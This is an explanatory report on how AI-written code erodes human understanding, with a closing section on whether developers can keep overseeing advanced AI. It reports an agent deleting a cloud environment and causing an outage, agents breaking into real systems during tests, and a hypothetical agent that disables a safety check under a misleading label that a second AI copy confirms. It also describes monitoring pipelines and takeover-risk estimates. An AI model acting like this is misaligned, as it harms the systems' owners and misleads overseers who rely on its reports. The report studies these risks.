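The time estimates adjust for differences between people and tasks. Participants missed 20% of the errors in their AI-produced code, compared with 11.5% in the code they wrote themselves. But they understood the AI-produced code much better than code they had never seen, so they must have learned something from prompting the model and working with its answers. A developer who inherits a colleague's program may understand it less well than one who generated the program with AI.

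Using AI saved time overall. Programming took about 14.5 minutes with AI and 24.7 minutes without it, while searching for errors took only half a minute longer with AI. But these times don't account for the errors nobody found, and one missed error in an invoice program could far outweigh the roughly ten minutes saved. The difference in time per error between AI-produced and handwritten code was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), so a repeat of the experiment might not find it.

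Memory explains part of the gap. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-produced code. That advantage will probably shrink after a programmer has been away from the code for a year. But the test seems to have measured more than memory, because people who rated their understanding higher also found errors faster.

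### Building a website with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used a coding agent, which edits files itself. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both systems ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

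The agent users finished sooner and met more of the task's requirements. All the students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts from it.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

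Across the four kinds of question, agent users scored 67% on average and chatbot users 84%. Agent users could barely recognise their own code when choosing between two extracts, where guessing would score 50%. This is weak evidence about comprehension, since people can understand a program without remembering its exact wording. Their low scores on what the code was for are more worrying.

The questions about changes come closest to testing whether people can predict what a system will do, and the groups did equally well on them. The researchers suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it.

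Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their own game, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. Agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher, which could easily be chance. But they had also started from more accurate games. When the researchers took that into account, the result reversed and agent users did worse. Their statistical model divides the difference like this:

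17.7 (better starting code) − 20.4 (weaker comprehension) + 6.5 (everything else) = 3.8 points

According to this analysis, the agent gave students better code to build on, but their weaker understanding of it cancelled out the benefit. This separation of the two effects is less certain than the comprehension scores, because the researchers assigned students to an agent or a chatbot but could not assign how well they understood the code. Students who understood more may also have differed in other ways.

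Beginners who used the agent understood their code less than more skilled students did, but their code was just as accurate. A teacher or manager who looked only at the finished games could not have told the two groups apart.

### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers learn a new tool while using AI, rather than whether they understand a particular program. The 52 developers, nearly all with at least four years' coding experience, had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions on request.

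Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without using AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, which supported the research. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why, a skill needed to supervise an AI programmer. The AI group finished the coding only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saved was small partly because some people spent more than 30% of their time writing questions to the assistant.

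Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. Some participants in Oertel and colleagues' study similarly said that the mistakes they had made while programming taught them where to look for the planted ones.

### Studies that found little difference

People may learn little about an unfamiliar program even when they change it by hand. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, asked 15 graduate students to add features to a sports website with about 3,800 lines of code. They worked for up to 30 minutes without AI, then up to 30 minutes with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. With Copilot, they did the first part of the task in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests instead of 4.2. They scored 52% on questions about the website's code without Copilot and 48% with it, a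 difference that could easily be due to chance.

With so few students, the experiment could have missed a real difference in either direction. The students also used Copilot in the second round, when they already knew the website, which should have raised their scores. But their understanding did not improve along with their results. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer but scored only 5 of 15 points for comprehension.

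Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) studied 21 developers who changed an unfamiliar program. Like Oertel and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues, they found that average comprehension was similar with and without AI. But one group, which the paper calls "AI-steered", did well only while they had AI, and struggled to explain the code or apply elsewhere what they had learned.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) observed ten experienced developers using Copilot on an unfamiliar program. For eight of them, how well they did the task matched how well they understood the solution. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, and the other passed few tests but explained it well. Ten people are too few to show how common either case is, but these two show why an overseer cannot infer understanding from working code.

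### How far the results apply to real software

Oertel and colleagues, Balepur and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and the earlier Copilot experiment all recorded lower average scores when AI wrote more of the code, though the difference in the Copilot experiment may have been due to chance. These results are reasonable evidence that the effect is real for small tasks. Its size in a company with millions of lines of code is much harder to estimate.

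Small tasks probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Each of Oertel and colleagues' tasks required only one method, a short named block of code. Several participants said they understood both versions about equally well because the tasks were so small, and they expected the difference to grow with the size of the program. A person can understand a 20-line method by rereading it, but may never have time to read 20,000 generated lines.

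The surprise tests may have the opposite effect. Oertel and colleagues cite memory experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues (2021), in which people who relied on an external aid did worse on an unexpected memory test. The harm almost disappeared when people who had to use the aid knew that the test was coming. In Balepur and colleagues' study, only 16% of participants had expected to extend their games later. A professional who knows she will have to maintain a program might pay more attention than the students did, if her deadlines allow it.

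The AI systems were also weaker than those programmers use in late 2026, and most of the experiments used chats or assistants rather than agents that work alone for hours. Better models could make the gap larger or smaller. Oertel and colleagues point out that a developer who rarely has to correct a model's code has less reason to study it. They add that a stronger model's code may be closer to what the developer expected, and so easier to follow.

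None of the experiments followed people for longer than a few hours. Qiao and colleagues cite a study of software projects by He and colleagues (2025), in which an AI coding tool sped up work for only the first two months, but the code stayed more complex. This is consistent with the idea that using AI brings early gains and later problems. But He and colleagues did not test how well the programmers understood the code, and people can understand complex code.

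The experiments also tested individuals, many of them students, while Storey's claim is about teams. A team might understand its code better than these results suggest if a colleague studies each generated change, or worse if everyone assumes someone else has. Nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on whole teams over months.

People seem to have some idea of how much they understand. In Balepur and colleagues' study, participants who rated their understanding higher generally scored higher, and agent users reported understanding their code less well than chatbot users did. These results are more encouraging than Shaw and Nave's finding about confidence. However, about half of Oertel and colleagues' participants rated their handwritten and AI-produced code the same, although on average they were better at finding errors in the handwritten code. Awareness may also not be enough to change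 what people do, since Balepur and colleagues' agent users still preferred the agent.

### Habits that went with better understanding

The way people used AI mattered at least as much as whether they used it. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of everyone in their study and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How developers used the AI | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
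| Generated code, then asked questions until they understood it | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI write everything | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started alone, then handed over more and more | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking the AI to find and fix errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

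Developers who followed the three more engaged patterns scored about as well as those without AI, or better. Those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix errors were the slowest and understood the least. But about 26 people were spread over six patterns, so each average comes from only a few developers.

People who checked the code more closely also tended to understand it better. In the Copilot experiment, students with above-average comprehension looked back at code they had just written or inserted about 11 times, while the others did so about twice. The lower-scoring students spent nearly three times as much of their session reading Copilot's replies, so reading what an AI writes is evidently not the same as working through it. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users who approved changes file by file averaged 78% on comprehension, compared with 62% for those who let changes through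 automatically. Both groups scored below the average for students who had written the code themselves.

Understanding also varied with how people phrased their requests. Those who translated the game's requirements into technical instructions understood their code better (74%) than those who pasted in the requirements (65%). Oertel and colleagues likewise found that participants who copied more of the task description into their prompts, and kept more of the AI's code unchanged, took longer to find errors. People who asked for explanations scored high in Shen and Tamkin's study, but the six students who asked Balepur and colleagues' agent to explain their project averaged only 64%.

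None of these comparisons shows that a habit causes understanding. Capable programmers may be more likely to check their work, and the students who reviewed file by file had also done better on a test of web programming before they started. To settle this, researchers would have to assign people to review file by file or to accept everything, and compare their scores.

The results suggest that heavy use of AI need not destroy understanding. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, which analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students, describes some who accepted AI's code without understanding it and others who used AI to help them understand. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review that discusses the diaries, argues that how often someone uses AI is a poor measure of comprehension debt. A developer can delegate a lot and still study the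 results, and a single critical component that nobody understands can put a whole project at risk.

### What working programmers report

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes mostly from programmers' own accounts. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources from February 2025 to September 2026. One author wrote that a failure that once took ten minutes to fix now required "a four-hour forensic investigation". Others said that engineers avoided parts of a system they no longer trusted, new colleagues took longer to settle in because nobody could explain past decisions, and reviewing code took up the time saved on writing it.

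These reports are testimony, so they can't show how common each problem is. People who write about AI online may be unusually enthusiastic or sceptical, many of these writers were responding to Storey's original post, and 11 of the sources came from companies or vendors. Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately did not count how often each problem came up, because such a count would be poor evidence about programmers in general. The reports do show what can go wrong, and they give researchers something to test.

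Many of the suggested remedies try to slow the production of code to a pace at which people can understand it. One programmer never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. Some teams use a "comprehension gate", a rule that nobody may add AI-written code to the product until a person can explain it. One author described an agent that quizzes the developer about new code and blocks the code until the developer answers correctly. Others accept shallow understanding of throwaway prototypes but insist that a person take charge of code that handles payments or deletes data.

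Storey recommends that developers explain code to each other when they did not write it, and that teams watch for warning signs, such as changes with unexpected results. She warns against having AI write the documentation as well as the code, because a team can then have pages of explanation that no member has absorbed. Tavantzis and colleagues add that managers should not use comprehension scores to judge individuals, because people would then have a reason to hide what they do not know.

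The experiments give some support to reviewing code in small pieces, but none of them tested a comprehension gate in a working team. Developers could also easily pass a gate if they were allowed to repeat the AI's own explanation. Asking them to predict the effect of a change would be a better check, as it would when AI explains old COBOL code.

Some teams no longer try to understand the code and leave its maintenance to AI. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that when a bug appears in code people cannot understand, he asks the AI to analyse and fix it, then reruns the tests. This can work well as long as the AI can find the fault and the tests cover everything that matters. If the AI fails to fix a serious fault, the team has to start learning how its own program works while customers wait for a fix.

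## 2025 and 2026: AI companies whose own code is mostly written by AI

Anthropic and Google report that AI writes most of their new code, and OpenAI has built an entire product without any handwritten code. If engineers at these companies stop understanding their own software, they will also stop understanding the training pipelines behind the models they are supposed to oversee. The companies have published more than most about using AI to write their code, but they also sell coding agents, which gives them a reason to report success.

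### How much of the code AI writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its shared codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024.

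The share of code written by AI depends heavily on what a company counts. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the company-wide average nearer 50% of merged lines. Redwood thought the figure might approach 90% if it included single-use scripts. Its estimate rested partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders cannot check it.

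Estimates also differed within Anthropic. In January 2026, the head of Claude Code said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while a spokesperson put it at 70 to 90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). The 80% figure from May is more precise because it covers only merged lines. Anthropic thinks it is slightly too low, since the company cannot trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than people. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that its engineers approved the code (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*).

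None of these percentages measures comprehension, because an engineer can study code that Claude typed or merge it unread.

The eightfold rise in output is also hard to interpret. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, suggests that AI may make code longer. In an earlier METR experiment, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Claude lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Staff may also be generating code of little value that they would never have written by hand. Kwa still thought that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

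Padding makes the line count a poor measure of productivity, but still a fair measure of how much there is to read. Kwa points out that the problem could reinforce itself, because researchers who produce code very quickly may have no time to read it, and unread code can become more bloated.

By August 2026, Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from about 1% early in the year, and was at least collaborating on more than 90%. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) also reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the tasks measured. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude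 itself measured the automation levels. It studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy graded how automated the work was.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. People were still steering the agents. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successfully completed agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

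### A million lines that nobody typed

In late August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI began building a software product under the rule that no person would write any of the code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the tools for managing them. According to *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), after five months the project had reached about a million lines, roughly 1,500 merged changes and hundreds of users inside OpenAI. The team later grew to seven engineers, and Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken them ten times as long.

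An engineer described a task and started an agent, which sometimes worked for more than six hours while the engineer slept. The agent reviewed its own change, asked other agents to review it, and revised it until they approved it. Human review was optional, and agents often merged their own work. The team required few checks before a merge, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

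That reasoning suits an internal product whose users can report a fault and wait for a fix, but not a company like Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in the 45 minutes it took to correct a fault.

### How long it would take to read

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each engineer would have had to read to keep up:

1,000,000 lines ÷ 1,500 changes ≈ 667 lines per change

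667 lines × 3.5 changes per engineer per day ≈ 2,300 lines per day

Michael Fagan, who introduced formal code inspections at IBM, reported in 1976 that a team of inspectors covered about 150 lines of code an hour. In a widely quoted 2006 study of programmers at Cisco, the software company SmartBear advised reviewers to stay below 300 to 500 lines an hour.

| Reading speed | Time to read 2,300 lines |
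|---|---|
| 150 lines an hour | 15.6 hours |
| 300 lines an hour | 7.8 hours |
| 500 lines an hour | 4.7 hours |

Reading everything would take an engineer more than half of an eight-hour day at 500 lines an hour, and the whole day at 300.

The real load was probably higher, because dividing the final size by the number of changes leaves out lines that agents wrote and later replaced. The figure of 3.5 changes a day also seems to include weekends. Three engineers working five-day weeks for five months would each have had to merge about 4.7 changes, or 3,100 lines, a day, although later recruits would have shared some of this work. But the million lines include documentation and minor internal tools, which people can read faster or skip.

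Reading all the code would have about doubled the team's work. At 300 lines an hour, one reading of a million lines takes about 417 eight-hour days, and the team had spent roughly 430 engineer-days on the project. By Lopopolo's estimate of the time saved, the team would still have finished about five times faster than by hand. A company can therefore have people read its AI-written code and keep much of the gain in speed, as long as faster competitors don't force it to give up the reading. But one reading would not necessarily give engineers what Naur called the program's theory.

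### Rules and documents in place of reading

The team organised the code mainly so that agents could understand it. Lopopolo writes that the code does not always match people's stylistic preferences, and that this is acceptable as long as the code is correct, maintainable and clear to future agents. The team replaced human reading with several other arrangements.

The team divided each area of the product, such as its settings, into six layers, from basic data types to the screens that users see. Code may depend on other layers in only one direction. A linter, a program that checks code without running it, enforces this rule, and its error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix a violation. Other rules limit the size of files and require consistent names.

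These layers serve the same purpose as Parnas's modules, and a linter enforces them more reliably than a busy reviewer would. But the linter can detect only the dependencies its rules describe. If one piece of code relies on another to list payments in a certain order, and the rules allow the two to communicate, the linter will not flag this dependency.

Anything the agents need to know has to be in the code repository, because they cannot use a decision that exists only in a chat message or an engineer's memory. The team first put all its guidance in one large file, which soon went out of date and left the agent less room for the task. The team then replaced the file with an index of about 100 lines that points to design documents, plans and a list of known technical debt. Another agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

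Writing down decisions should reduce what Storey calls intent debt. It also makes the project an informal test of Naur's claim that documents cannot pass on a program's theory, because each new agent has to work from the repository and its general training. After five months, agents could still add features, fix reported bugs and merge the results, which is some evidence against the strongest version of Naur's claim. However, engineers who had been there from the start still chose the work and stepped in when an agent struggled, and Naur's compiler had about ten years to decay.

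The code began to decay because Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. When they could no longer keep pace, they wrote down a set of principles and had agents look for violations and propose repairs. People can review most of these repairs in less than a minute. Lehman thought every program in use requires this kind of constant upkeep, and agents have made it much less work for the engineers. But Lopopolo says the team does not yet know "how architectural coherence evolves over years in a fully agent-generated system".

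Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, noted in *Harness Engineering* (2026), an outside assessment, that all these measures concern the code's internal quality. She found no account of how the team verified that the product did what it should, and added that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Her criticism is slightly too strong, because Lopopolo describes agents that operate the product, reproduce a bug and record a video of the repaired version. But he does not say how many faults reached users or how well the engineers could explain the code.

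Codex also wrote the linters and tests, so an agent's misunderstanding could appear in both the code and the checks on it. But a linter produces the same result every time it runs on the same code, and a person can read its rules much faster than a million lines of code.

### AI as the reviewer

Anthropic has met the same limit on people's time. It reports that human review has become a bottleneck as staff merge more code, and warns that this could hold back AI development overall if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The problem extends beyond AI companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted coding agents at different times. After adoption, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Reviewers at these firms were evidently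 still examining the changes they received.

Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. The company tested this review on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. Skilled engineers had written that code and missed those bugs, so the review improves safety.

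The result applies to AI review added to a company's existing checks, not to AI review that replaces human review. Suppose engineers write 100 bugs and human reviewers catch 80, leaving 20 to cause incidents. Adding an AI reviewer that catches a third of those 20 leaves about 13. If the company then drops human review, and the AI catches 90% of the 80 bugs that people used to catch, it misses 8 of those as well as the 13. That means 21 bugs reach customers, slightly more than when people did all the reviewing. Anthropic's test covered only bugs that had already caused incidents, so it did not measure how many of the bugs caught by human reviewers the AI would also catch.

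Claude may also be worse at finding bugs in its own code than in code written by people. If Claude misunderstands what a function is for when writing code that uses it, another copy reviewing that code may make the same mistake. Anthropic has not published a separate figure for bugs in code that Claude wrote.

### Outages and what caused them

If companies are merging code that nobody understands, some of it should eventually fail in public. But it is hard to attribute an outage to AI-written code because companies seldom publish the history of the faulty lines. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations had suffered outages because of AI code. This figure shows that such outages are common, but it doesn't establish what caused any particular outage or whether human programmers would have made fewer mistakes.

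One of the better-documented cases involved an agent's actions rather than code it had written. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had interrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours in December 2025, after it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad access permissions, not the AI. Both accounts can be true, and narrower permissions would have limited what the agent could do, regardless of why it chose to delete the environment.

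Within five days in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, US air traffic and several large companies, including the bank Chase. They looked at first like a clearer case, but Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage, according to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), a newsletter by a software developer. In July, Microsoft had installed a faulty fix on the servers that handle traffic to its office software. The fault had no effect for more than three months, until a particular kind of load made the servers lock up.

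AI seems to have contributed indirectly to some of the other outages. It had found large numbers of security flaws, and companies hurried to repair them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of the repairs caused system failures. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that banks and the National Security Agency reportedly gave this explanation. *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026) is more cautious, citing industry specialists' view that the outages "may be linked" to the speed of the changes.

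These outages are therefore consistent with the concern that AI can speed up one stage of the work more than the next stage can handle, but they are not evidence that AI writes worse code than people do. Anthropic had noticed this problem by June, when its Mythos Preview model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software and repairing flaws had become harder than finding them. An engineer who has a day to repair an unfamiliar system is more likely to break something than one who has a month, whether a person or an AI found the flaw.

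### AI as the explainer

The same tools can also help people understand code. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Of those surveyed, 42% used Claude every day to understand existing code. The security team used Claude Code for this more than for anything else, mostly to work out the security implications of code in other parts of the company. Someone who joins an old project can ask Claude why a function exists instead of waiting for the one colleague who knows.

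Agents also do maintenance that people put off. In the survey, staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, including repairs to badly structured code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. When a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time and found the debugging option responsible in about two hours. Anthropic would normally expect that to take two or three days.

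Such a tool would have helped the disability agency's programmers. Much of what makes old software hard to understand is accumulated clutter, and a company that can remove it cheaply has less to understand. If Lehman was right about complexity, this is a strong reason to expect AI-maintained software to age better than the software of the 1970s did.

But the survey also suggests that engineers learn less about a system when they get answers so easily. One explained that when you debug a hard problem by hand, you read code that turns out to be irrelevant, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". Claude takes the engineer directly to the fault. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude requires coding skills that relying on it may weaken. Bainbridge had described the same irony in plant operators. Some of Anthropic's engineers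 solve problems without AI to stay in practice, while others think they will not need the old skills again.

Colleagues also talk to each other less about code. One employee sent 80 to 90% of their questions to Claude, and a senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, though those staff learned faster and got better answers. OpenAI says its researchers post fewer requests in a main technical help channel and that one team has stopped holding its help sessions. If Naur was right about how newcomers acquire a program's theory, conversations between colleagues also kept that theory in several people's minds.

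Employees volunteered for the survey and their answers were not anonymous, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. In August 2025, more than half of the staff said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. By May 2026, one employee was describing days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

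### Whose understanding it is

It may seem pedantic to say that an engineer doesn't understand the code if she can get a good explanation of any part of it within a minute. Engineers on large teams already rely on what their colleagues know. An AI agent is in some respects a better source than a colleague, since it remains available and can read the whole repository.

If she can use the explanation to correctly predict the effect of a change, she understands that part of the program, even though she learned it from Claude. She doesn't understand it if she only passes her manager's question to the agent and the answer back. The company is then like a firm that relies entirely on an outside contractor. It can still maintain its software as long as the agent remains available and competent, but the agent can't supply a reason that nobody recorded.

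A firm cannot judge a contractor's work from the contractor's explanations alone, and engineers face the same problem when the AI system they oversee is also the one explaining the code to them. Suppose an agent disables a slow safety check to finish a training run on time, and labels the change "faster start-up". An engineer asks another copy of the model what the change does. The copy reads the label, confirms that start-up is faster, and reports only that. The engineer could then approve a change she would have rejected if she had known it disabled the check, even if neither copy tried to deceive her.

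Companies can reduce this risk by running the code to see whether it behaves as the model described. This makes an explanation of code easier to check than a model's explanation of its own calculations. Companies can also ask a model from a different developer to explain the code, since it may not make the same mistakes, or have engineers trace a random sample of changes. But deciding which behaviour to test and recognising a wrong answer still require people who can read the code.

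At Anthropic, automated systems now do most of the checking of what AI agents do. They screen every action before an agent carries it out, and in August 2026 they blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Other monitors review completed work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination. According to IT之家, about 50 of those go to a human reviewer.

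## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over whether developers can keep overseeing advanced AI

When a company runs tens of thousands of agents and has people read about 50 flagged transcripts a week, software does almost all of the checking. Some experts expect arrangements like this to keep working as AI becomes more capable, because people have learned to manage other dangerous technologies. Others expect them to fail, possibly within a few years and with catastrophic results.

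### Why some experts expect control to last

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a May 2024 post on X that demanding a way to control superhuman AI now was like demanding a way to make transatlantic jets safe in 1925. Nobody could have done that before the jet engine existed, but engineers later did it through decades of careful refinement.

The history of the Comet, the first jet airliner, supports him. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put the body of another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as a long series of flights would, until the metal cracked. The builders had not understood how quickly their aircraft would wear out. They learned this by studying its failures, and later designers allowed for it.

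However, LeCun's argument offers little reassurance about the language models that companies are making more capable now. In slides for a 2023 talk, he described language models that write one token at a time as "not controllable". He wants to replace them with systems that plan their actions within safety limits their engineers have built in.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people can stay in control without a new kind of AI or other technical breakthroughs. They do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person to start approving actions without checking them or the company to lose out to less careful rivals. They prefer methods from other fields, such as circuit breakers, regular audits, reversible actions, and giving each system access only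 to what its task requires. Most of these methods can work even if nobody can explain the system.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expected organisations to try AI on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones, so that a system that misread its instructions would fail early, while the damage was small. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that controlling AI without alignment did not seem "particularly hard". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

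Kapoor and Narayanan became more cautious after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they still treat these incidents mainly as security failures, and think known methods would have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. But they now say that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will remain possible only with enough investment. They admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. This last admission weakens their argument for gradual trust, because the agents did harm during testing, before anyone had trusted them with a real task.

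AI companies' own commitments are mostly about what they will try to do. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. In September, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so, in a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

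A company can also withdraw its promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, even if its rivals did not do the same. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

### Why others expect developers to lose control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that companies grow AI rather than craft it, so engineers cannot choose which goals a model ends up pursuing.

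The Comet's engineers could study the wreckage and try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that AI developers will not have a second chance. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, and their methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

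The book's conclusion also depends on the claim that training would give a superhuman system goals that conflict with human survival. The record of older software does not help in judging that claim, because a payment program does not pursue goals.

Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, once led alignment research at OpenAI, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026, he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

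Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year alone at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If both estimates rest on the same assumptions, they imply about a 30% chance (10 ÷ 33) that such a system, if it arrived, would lead to a takeover within the year.

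These figures are one expert's judgement. He could not have calculated them from past cases, because there has never been an AI takeover.

### The argument from the record

The history of older systems is relevant to this dispute, but it takes several steps to get from a payment program to superintelligence:

1. People who build complex systems often do not understand them well enough to predict what they will do.
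2. Developers of advanced AI are in at least as weak a position.
3. Overseers without that understanding will miss some harmful behaviour, or respond to it in ways that do not work.
4. Advanced AI will weaken the protections that kept most earlier failures tolerable, such as external limits, time to react and the chance to repair the damage.

The first three claims support the modest conclusion that we should not expect a company to be able to oversee an AI system just because the company built it. The stronger conclusion, that developers run a serious risk of permanently losing oversight, also requires the claim about weakened protections.

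### Why the record gives no failure rate

The word "often" in the first claim is hard to justify, because investigators write reports about disasters but nobody reports on systems that work correctly even though no one understands them, such as an old payroll program that still pays everyone the right amount.

Suppose a researcher finds ten official reports about firms that lost control of software nobody understood. Two very different histories could lie behind them:

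| | Firms running such software | Firms that lost control | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| History B | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The researcher has the same ten reports either way. To tell the histories apart, she has to count the firms that had no disaster. She also needs the failure rate among firms that do understand their software. If firms that don't understand theirs fail at the same rate, she has no evidence that lack of understanding made failure more likely.

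The cases from Knight Capital to Anthropic's test environments have this problem, so they cannot show how often builders lose control. LeCun's comparison has the same problem, because he chose a technology that became very safe. Somebody else could choose passenger airships, which airlines gave up after the Hindenburg burned in 1937.

A count of known failures could also be too low. Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its model's break-ins, and companies may never notice others.

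The selection problem weakens the modest conclusion less. One clear exception is enough to show that we can't assume a firm can control a system just because it built it. A case can also show how a failure happened, which helps engineers prevent the next one even if they don't know how common such failures are.

The claim that AI developers are in at least as weak a position is easier to support. Nobody can fully explain a trained model, and agents now write code faster than engineers can comfortably read it. But AI developers can run experiments that were impossible in many earlier cases. Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 in the middle of its break-in and change its inputs, for example, while regulators had no way to rerun the Flash Crash. So far, such experiments have not given developers a reliable way to predict how a model will behave in untested conditions.

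### What external limits need in order to work

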